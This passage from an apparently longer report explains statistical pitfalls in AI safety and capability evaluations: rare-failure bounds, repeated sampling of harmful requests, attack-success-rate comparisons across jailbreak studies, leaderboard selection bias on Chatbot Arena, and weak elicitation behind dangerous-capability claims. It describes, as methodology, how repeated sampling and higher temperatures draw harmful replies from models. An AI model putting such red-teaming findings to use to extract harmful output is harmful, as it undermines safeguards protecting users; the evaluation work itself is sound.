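$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a test has *n* independent runs and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million uses. It could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish the two. An evaluator who wants an upper limit of one expected failure per million uses needs about 3 million clean runs. If the true rate is at that limit, there is still a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million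 uses.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble actual use. If the 300 runs are all short questions and customers hold long conversations, the 1% limit does not apply to the conversations. Similarly, 100 runs of each of three prompts put an upper limit on the failure rate for those three prompts, but provide little evidence about a fourth. The calculation also assumes a perfect scorer. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 2%.

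### Three runs compared with a hundred

Evaluators often repeat each prompt three times as a compromise between cost and depth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared this practice with deeper testing. It tested four models, ranging from the small open-weight Gemma 3N to GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts, five from each detailed risk category of the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. With three runs at temperature 0, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failure.

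Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe failed on some runs. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Failures included incoherent replies as well as harmful ones, so these rates overstate how often the models gave harmful replies.

Broadwater's basic finding is what probability theory predicts. A prompt that fails 20% of the time passes all three runs 51% of the time, and three clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 63%. But Broadwater also claims that the failure rate rises with the number of runs, so that testing with few runs systematically underestimates it. This is a mistake, or at least a confusing description. An average over three independent runs is noisier than an average over a hundred, but has the same expected value. The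 share of prompts that have failed at least once is what rises with more runs. In Broadwater's main test, three runs were enough to find an average failure rate of 14.4%.

If a company with a fixed budget only wants the average failure rate, running 3,000 different prompts once each usually gives a better estimate than running 30 prompts 100 times each. It needs repeated runs to find out which prompts fail intermittently.

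### One greedy reply compared with many samples

Many safety tests use *greedy decoding* (temperature 0), in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it reduces each prompt to a single yes or no. If the greedy reply is a refusal, the prompt counts as safe, even if ordinary sampling would produce a harmful reply 30% of the time.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) set out this argument formally in *Stochastic CHAOS*. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful reply has a 15% chance of producing at least one in 16 samples, yet adds nothing to the failure rate under greedy decoding. The paper's tables of this gap for named models illustrate the formula and aren't evidence about those models, because the captions refer to "simulated values" and "our simulations".

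Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open-weight models 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1, and an automatic judge scored them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 samples |
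|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the greedy test but differ by ten points in the test with 10,000 samples per request. The right-hand column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so a request with one harmful reply counts the same as a request with 5,000. It doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B complies with 74% of harmful requests in ordinary use. The temperature also differed between the two tests, so the table can't separate its effect from that of the number of samples.

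With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can report failures that didn't happen. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests will seem to have a harmful reply even if the model never gives one. On Olmo-3-7B's replies, the judge's rate of wrong flags can't have been above about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have produced more than the 17.9% observed. But the rate may have been higher on other models' replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge error could affect their estimates.

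Greedy replies do give some information about sampled replies. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a low risk of harmful replies, even at temperature 2, on prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. This suggests that the risk missed by greedy decoding is mostly in requests that the model refuses, where sampling can lead it away from the refusal. On such requests, 43% of samples at temperature 2 differed from the greedy wording within four tokens, but about half of these were still refusals.

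Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, after which the replies diverge. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Larsen estimates that a test with one run per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

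An evaluator should therefore test at the temperature that customers will use. They can reasonably add a greedy run to check whether an update has changed the model, since greedy decoding removes most random variation.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, and it still misses failures that happen once in a million. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. It has three steps:

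1. Make a deliberately less safe copy of the model, which gives harmful replies more often.
2. Sample replies from the copy and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it.

For $m$ sampled replies $x_1,\dots,x_m$, with $p$ for the original model's probability of a reply, $q$ for the copy's, and $h$ equal to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

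$$\hat Q=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original's replies are harmful, and 1 in 10 of the copy's. A sample of 500 replies from the copy contains about 50 harmful ones. If the original was a thousand times less likely to produce each of them, its estimated rate of harmful replies is $50\times0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

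In the experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It has several limits:

- It needs access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.
- If the copy rarely produces a kind of harmful reply that the original does produce, a small sample will probably miss it and give too low an estimate.
- Nobody can check the smallest estimates directly. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion, far below what 10,000 samples can confirm.
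- The result applies to one exact wording. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases.

The last limit is probably the most important in practice, because customers don't all use the same wording. Angell and colleagues address it by estimating the risk for many wordings and predicting the highest risk in a larger set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of wordings with a risk no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $N$ new wordings exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^N$.

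Predictions made from 30% of 7,725 paraphrases fitted the rest well. But these were paraphrases of only 309 requests, so a random split would leave nearly every request with paraphrases in both parts. The test would then cover new wordings but almost no new subjects, and the risk of new wordings is easier to predict.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that obtain a harmful output, under a stated counting rule. Researchers use it to compare attacks or models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They say rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. In practice, this requires the same number of attempts per request, requests that represent the same kind of harm,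 and a judge that is valid for both of the attacks or models being compared.

A published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% counted a request as successful if any of 392 replies succeeded, while the 31% was based on a single reply per request. A request with only a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so the published figures can't show which attack is better.

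Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much of the 89% method's success came from the sampling settings it varied. On 100 requests, the single-reply success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures spread roughly the same average over more requests, as in the even and concentrated cases above. In a separate test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The judges weren't identical, but a new attack clearly needs to beat simple repetition before anyone credits its design.

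Some of those 160 requests also did not clearly violate the policies they were supposed to violate. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which those policies do not prohibit on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, might violate it for seven and clearly would not for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

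Judges can bias a comparison even when their overall accuracy is the same for both models. If a model's true rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for single replies is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for one model, and catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the other.

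Repeated attempts and judge errors can also affect the same score. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0%. With 100 replies each, it was 50% when scored by an LLM judge and 100% when scored by a program that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, including some that were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the judge against human labels for each reply, so the 50% is also uncertain. But the 0% is clearly a poor guide to what a persistent user could obtain.

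The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In the same paper, one attack scored 32 points higher than another on the model Vicuna when the first could generate up to 25 replies and the second only one. When both could generate five, the first scored 50 points lower. This change also altered how the first attack searched, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

Many papers don't define what counts as success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on *red teaming*, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Attack success rates appeared in 66 of the 76, but only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the judging. The review covers papers from major conferences that describe themselves as red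 teaming, so the shares may differ in other papers.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight published scorers to the same replies. On 520 replies from Llama-3, one classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The classifiers also gave conflicting results on whether Llama-3 was safer than Llama-2, although the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

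Reading the replies explained most of the disagreement. The classifier with the low rate missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found, mainly fake news and fake reviews. The one with the high rate flagged 34 replies that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. There was only one annotator, so the 5.0% reference rate could itself be wrong. But counting refusals as harmful is wrong under almost any definition, whereas excluding fake news may be legitimate if the report says so.

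A report can give most of the necessary information in a few lines, as in this example: "12 of 50 requests (24%) produced at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. Of all 500 replies, 31 (6.2%) were harmful. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 harmful replies and 49 of 50 harmless ones." If the report also states the definition of harm and the temperature, a reader can see how often the model gives harmful replies and how many requests produce at least one within ten attempts.

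## Choosing which models and benchmarks to report

A developer may have summary scores for several versions of its model on several benchmarks. It usually reports one version and some of the benchmarks. Even if every score is sound, publishing only the highest ones makes the model look better than it is. The size of the error depends on how noisy the scores are and how many the developer chose from.

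### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 80% on some test. Each version answers its own random sample of 400 questions, which gives each measured score a standard deviation of 2 points. Some versions get a lucky sample and score 82% or 83%, and the company publishes the highest score.

If $N$ independent scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the highest is

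$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+\sigma e_N,\qquad e_N=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Only $e_N$ depends on the number of versions.

| Versions tried | $e_N$ | Expected excess if $\sigma$ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
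| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The best of the ten versions will score 83.1% on average, 3.1 points too high. An auditor who checked its case-level record would find nothing wrong, because the version really did get that score. But if the company tested it again on 400 new questions, its expected score would be 80%.

The bias is smaller when all the versions answer the same questions. An easy set of questions then raises every version's score equally, so $\sigma$ includes only the noise that differs between versions, such as the randomness in their replies.

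Choosing the best version separately for each benchmark inflates the average more than choosing one version for all of them. With five equally good versions and ten benchmarks, taking the best score on each benchmark adds about 2.3 points to every score, and therefore to the average. Picking the one version with the highest average adds only about 0.7 points, because averaging over ten benchmarks reduces the noise. The scores from the first method also almost certainly don't belong to any single model, since the chance that the same version comes first on all ten benchmarks is about 1 in 2 million.

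### Picking a version that really is better

Developers have to choose a version to release, and choosing the one that tests best is sensible. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Write $\tau$ for the standard deviation of the versions' true scores and $\sigma$ for the noise. On average, the winner's measured lead over the family's mean is $e_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the share of it that is real is

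$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

For the best of ten versions, this gives:

| True spread $\tau$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the company has found a better model and its score is nearly right, while in the first row it has not found a better model. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell which row applies. A fresh test of the chosen version helps distinguish the two cases, because only the real part of its lead persists. This works only if customers get the version the company tested.

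### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Each such contest is a *battle*. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ such that

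$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

The published Arena score puts these strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles. Two models that have never faced each other can be compared if they have opponents in common. The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a representative sample of that model's battles, which is not true if a developer tests several versions and publishes only the luckiest.

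*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The public data left out battles with unreleased models, so the team also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the models in each one who they were. Twenty-seven unreleased versions on the main leaderboard identified themselves as Meta's, and the team found another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 and Amazon 7. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models, so these counts probably exaggerate how much more it tested than its rivals. Some attributions also rest on little evidence, since a few of the "Meta" versions identified themselves only once or twice.

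Arena let developers see their models' private scores before deciding which models to release, and it did not publish the scores of the rest. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one developer tested 27 versions privately and made one model public, which took second place on the leaderboard.

To estimate the benefit of picking the best of several versions, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score. The gain is about 100 points from ten versions in the paper's summary box, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

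The researchers, several of whom work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, also ran a real test. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

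### The operators' reply

LMArena, the company that ran the site and now calls itself Arena, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of spread and had nothing to do with real Arena scores. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. A technical note making the same case, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the paper's simulation mixes real differences between versions, which a benchmark should detect, with luck, which fades as new votes arrive.

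This criticism is largely right. The 95% intervals for the two identical copies extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. At that noise level, the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 17 points by luck, and the best of 27 about 22. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65, far more than the 11 points expected from noise. Even the 50-point gain from 20 versions would be mostly real improvement, with about 8 points due to luck by the formula above.

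The 11-point estimate is also favourable. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with 1,000 votes per version instead of 3,000, the same 50 versions would gain about 19 points. Either gain is enough to change a ranking on a leaderboard where four models can fall within 17 points.

LMArena also replied that the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, because their scores have overlapping intervals. This is true, since two identical copies with this much noise would differ by about 12 points on average, which makes a gap of 17 unremarkable. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a developer exploits this noise by publishing the higher score. The result for the 32B versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the lowest and highest they obtained.

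The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues say only some developers knew they could test many versions, and they found no private versions from academic laboratories. LMArena says the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Both accounts could be true, since a published policy can still benefit mainly the companies with many versions to submit. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes with the companies it says received favours and LMArena was defending its own product.

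Another disagreement was mostly about whether "open-source" includes open-weight models. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, because it counted 40.9% for all open models. In the paper's later text, fully open-source models have 8.9% of the data and open-weight models have 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

### What private versions gain besides luck

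Each extra version also collects prompts from real visitors. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of examples and comparing the resulting models with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
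|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena points out that an LLM judge, not human voters, scored ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain in Arena score. That is a fair objection to using the result to estimate the size of the effect, but the experiment still undermines LMArena's broader claim that any non-trivial boost in Arena score must come from substantial improvements to the model. A model can get better at the kind of prompt Arena visitors write without getting better at much else. New votes from the same visitors would confirm such a gain, because the model did get better at their prompts.

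Arena's operators also decide which models stay in the contest. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models included only 47. Retirement was somewhat more common for open-weight models (87.8%) than for proprietary ones (80%). Retiring models can affect rankings if visitors' prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models, the prompts shifted from one type of task to another halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order, because its score still reflected the old tasks and the other models' scores partly depended on it.

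Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Extra battles make a model's score more precise and give its developer more data, but they don't by themselves raise the score.

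### Which recommendations Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 adopts one of them fully.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every submitted version's score permanently | Scores of unreleased versions go privately to the developer |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap; developers may test several versions if capacity allows |
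| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Choose pairs of models that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | A public list |

LMArena's sampling rule has moved towards treating models equally. Under its September 2025 policy, a model was more likely to appear if its score was higher or more uncertain.

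Arena also introduced a partial remedy that wasn't among the five. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked a model's score "preliminary" if the model first appeared anonymously, and it keeps the label until the model has received enough new votes after release. Arena had originally planned to label a score only when the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

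New votes remove the selection bias completely only if the old votes are excluded from the score. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from the selection stage, which had a bias of 11 points, with 2,000 new votes, the combined score would still have a bias of 6.6 points. A score computed from the new votes alone would be noisier but would have no selection bias.

Outsiders still can't check how much selection took place. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. Its September 2025 and April 2026 policies mention only a fraction of the data. Even the full set of public votes would leave out the losing private versions, whose scores an auditor needs.

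The paper is correct that developers could test many versions privately and publish the best, a practice LMArena defends and doesn't deny. It is also correct that this biases scores upward, which follows from the mathematics. However, the 100-point gain it claims is not a sound estimate of the bias. For a developer that tests dozens of similar versions, the bias is probably 10 to 25 points, or less if new votes replace the old ones.

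### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, soon after the private tests. The version of its Maverick model that had reached second place on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one that people could download. In a statement that week, reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked well below the experimental one.

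The experimental version's score was misleading because customers couldn't get that version. The score may have been accurate, and a second test of the same version could have confirmed it.

Meta rejected the accusation of manipulation. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a brief news summary, says that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle said results were hard to replicate because of differences between cloud services. Such differences can be large, as shown by how widely GLM-4.6's scores vary between hosts. They could explain why users found the released model worse than expected, but not why the version on Arena had different training.

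In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he told the *Financial Times* the results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI evaluation, quotes him as saying in the same interview that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

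If LeCun is right, Meta did what the hypothetical company did with its five versions, except that the versions really differed. The effect can then be much larger than 2.3 points. Here is an invented example:

| | Score from human voters | Maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Version tuned for conversation | 1400 | 70% |
| Version tuned for maths | 1320 | 82% |
| Published as one model | 1400 | 82% |

A report can mislead by combining scores from two versions of a model, one pleasant to talk to and the other good at maths. Someone who buys the model for a tutoring service would expect both qualities and be disappointed by either version, even though repeating the tests would reproduce both published scores.

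LeCun was in a senior position to know, and his account fits what Arena found. But he was leaving the company and openly critical of it, and a short remark in an interview doesn't establish which versions produced which scores. His remark is the main evidence for the wider claim about other benchmarks, though the use of a special version on Arena is well established.

Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. The September 2025 policy had no such rule.

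### Choosing the benchmarks

A developer can get a similar effect with only one version by choosing which benchmark results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 20 benchmarks, but the difference between them varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the five most favourable results, its model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points on average. Even if the rival is better by 2 points overall, the published lead will still be about 1.6 points.

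More data won't necessarily correct this, because if the model really is stronger on those five benchmarks, a retest will show the same lead. The error is in treating the five selected benchmarks as representative of the other 15.

A developer may have good reasons to leave out a benchmark. Every model may score near 100% on it, its tasks may be broken, or it may be irrelevant to the product. OpenAI explained why it abandoned SWE-bench Verified and published the audit figures behind its decision, whereas a developer hiding a poor result would drop the benchmark quietly. Readers can often detect quiet omissions by comparing the list of benchmarks with the one in the developer's previous report. If an independent evaluator has tested the new model on a missing benchmark, that score shows whether the omission hid a poor result.

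It is harder to say how common favourable selection is across the industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the same kind of statistical model as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, includes one of the few direct tests. The researchers reasoned that if developers train for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering results, models should look more capable on the benchmarks that developers publish than on others.

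One study divided its benchmarks into two groups, classing a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one leading developer had ever published its own model's score on it. The study then estimated the models' capabilities from each group and compared the estimates. The scale needs a reference benchmark, or anchor, so the comparison was repeated with 20 different anchors. On average, estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a difference of that size would raise a score from 50% to about 53%.

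This is some evidence against large, industry-wide inflation, but it doesn't rule out inflation by a particular developer, because averaging over many models could hide the effect of one developer gaming its results. The grouping is also crude, because one published score from one company puts a benchmark in the optimized-for group for every company. Suppose one developer publishes scores on benchmarks 1 to 10 because they make its model look good, and a rival publishes scores on 11 to 20 for the same reason. All 20 count as optimized-for, so the comparison doesn't detect either developer's selection. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the true difference is zero.

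### Reporting the selection

The easiest safeguard is for the developer to state how many versions it tested and how it chose between them. The count should include the same model with different prompts or settings if the developer would have published any of those results. This count matters more when AI agents run experiments unattended, since they can try hundreds of versions. Multiplying $e_N$ by the standard error of one score gives a rough upper limit on the average bias from luck. If a developer reports the best of 20 versions with a standard error of 1.5 points, luck probably contributed no more than about 2.8 points on average. Luck contributes less when the versions differ in true performance or answer the same questions.

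The developer should also choose the list of benchmarks before seeing the new model's results, and publish a score for every one. If a benchmark turns out to be broken, the report can give the score and explain why readers should ignore it. Benchmarks added later can appear under a separate heading. The developer could still choose a favourable list, because people who have worked on a model for months know its strengths. Reusing last year's list and explaining any changes makes this harder.

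Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish the score of every submission and not allow any to be withdrawn. They accept that developers have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased models secret, but a leaderboard could publish the scores under code names once the chosen model is released. LMArena's mid-2025 policy already allowed it to release data about unlisted models under the label "anonymous", so secrecy seems a weak reason to hide the scores permanently. Capping the number of versions a developer can submit would also help, although the developer could still test versions elsewhere and submit only the best one.

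Finally, the developer should test the chosen version on fresh cases and lead the report with that result. A developer without a second test set can split the first one before testing any versions. With 400 questions, it could use 200 to choose a version and the other 200 to test that version. The standard deviation of the final score rises from 2 points to about 2.8, but the selection no longer biases the score. Dropping crashed or failed runs from the second test would bias it again.

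Fresh test cases have to be new to the model as well as to the evaluator. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts sent to Cohere's models on Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A version tuned on December's prompts would therefore have been trained on part of January's test.

Every score should also be listed with the exact name of the version that produced it, and that version should be the one on sale. The company can publish results from experimental versions in a separate column. In the invented example, the table would then show a conversational model that scored 70% in maths next to a maths model that scored lower with voters, and the tutoring company could decide which one it needs.

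## Stating what the results mean for safety

Once a developer has chosen which version and which scores to publish, it has to explain what the scores mean. It usually does this in a *system card*, the document in which it reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. Readers can draw the wrong conclusion about how dangerous the model is even when every number in the card is correct.

### From a score to a safety claim

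Suppose the system card for model A contains this invented sentence: "Model A scored 52.5% on our laboratory test, below the level of a science undergraduate, so it does not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons." The claim takes five steps:

1. *Test:* the developer gave model A 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong.
2. *Score:* model A answered 105 correctly.
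3. *Comparison:* science undergraduates averaged 60% on the same questions.
4. *Threshold:* the developer had decided that a score below 60% would show that the model lacks the dangerous skill.
5. *Conclusion:* a novice would get no meaningful help from the model.

The threshold is based on the assumption that picking an answer from a list is much easier than guiding a beginner through real laboratory work. If that's true, a model that can't pick the right answers presumably can't guide a beginner either. A model that does pick them might still be unable to guide one, so a high score would be only weak evidence of danger.

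Now suppose model A refused 60 of the 200 questions and the scorer counted each refusal as wrong. Model A scored 75% on the 140 questions it answered. Its overall score of 52.5% accurately describes what an ordinary customer would get. But the threshold was meant to address people who find a way around the refusals, and for them the model may score well above 60%.

### Why weak elicitation favours a safety claim

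*Elicitation* is the effort made to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. Write $C$ for the score a model would get with the best available elicitation, $S$ for the score the evaluator measured, and $e$ for the shortfall. Ignoring noise and leaked answers,

$$S = C - e,\qquad e\ge 0$$

If a developer claims that its model can score at least 50%, weak elicitation can't make the claim false, because $C$ is at least as high as $S$. A claim that the model is below a danger threshold of 60% is true only if $S+e<60$. Model A's measured score is 7.5 points below that threshold, so the claim is false if better prompts, more tools or fewer refusals would add at least that much.

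The same developer therefore gains from high scores in its launch announcement and from low scores in the dangerous-capabilities section of its system card. One check is to compare the test settings in the two places. If the model had a large token budget and a full set of tools for the coding benchmarks, but a small budget and no tools for the virology questions, the low virology score is weak evidence of what it can do.

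*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, illustrates how much weaker elicitation could lower a score. Its sample table for a fictional model gives 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with extra software around the model, and 63.7% with that software, larger limits and the best of five replies. Only the last result would raise concern under the 60% threshold used in another of the paper's examples.

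Elicitation can also overstate ability. In the sample text, the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring of the five replies, which an attacker without the answer key couldn't do. On questions with five options, random guessing gets 20% right with one try and 67% under the best-of-five rule. Overstating ability is the safer error when a report claims that a model is below a threshold, but the report has to state the rule or readers will misjudge the model's ability.

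Developers can remove the effect of refusals by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, but this version isn't always more capable. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI system card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training the other version not to refuse had damaged it. Testing both versions and comparing the higher score with the threshold is a sensible precaution.

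### Human experts and earlier models as comparisons

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Adding the expert scores to Google's chart shows that the model was not only somewhat better than the last one but also at about expert level on these tests.

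The comparison with human experts is imperfect because, on the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while the model had to pick only one, which is easier. But leaving out human scores is worse, because a report may then compare each release only with the previous one. If every release scores 6 points more than the last, five releases add 30 points, and each report can still describe a modest improvement.

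An unsuitable human baseline can bias a claim in either direction. Experts who have little time or no reason to try hard will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while specialists tested only on their own subject will score high, which makes the model look safer. In another of STREAM's invented examples, experts average 62% over a whole test, but microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens. A developer whose model scores 65% on both the whole test and those questions could truthfully write "above experts" or "below experts".

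The format of the questions can hide progress from one model to the next. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this skill.

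Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling. This is plausible, but OpenAI's version also had slightly different questions, which might explain part of the change. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it. The case is still a warning against treating "no improvement over the last model" as evidence of safety when evaluators have tried only one format.

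### Thresholds vague enough to fit any result

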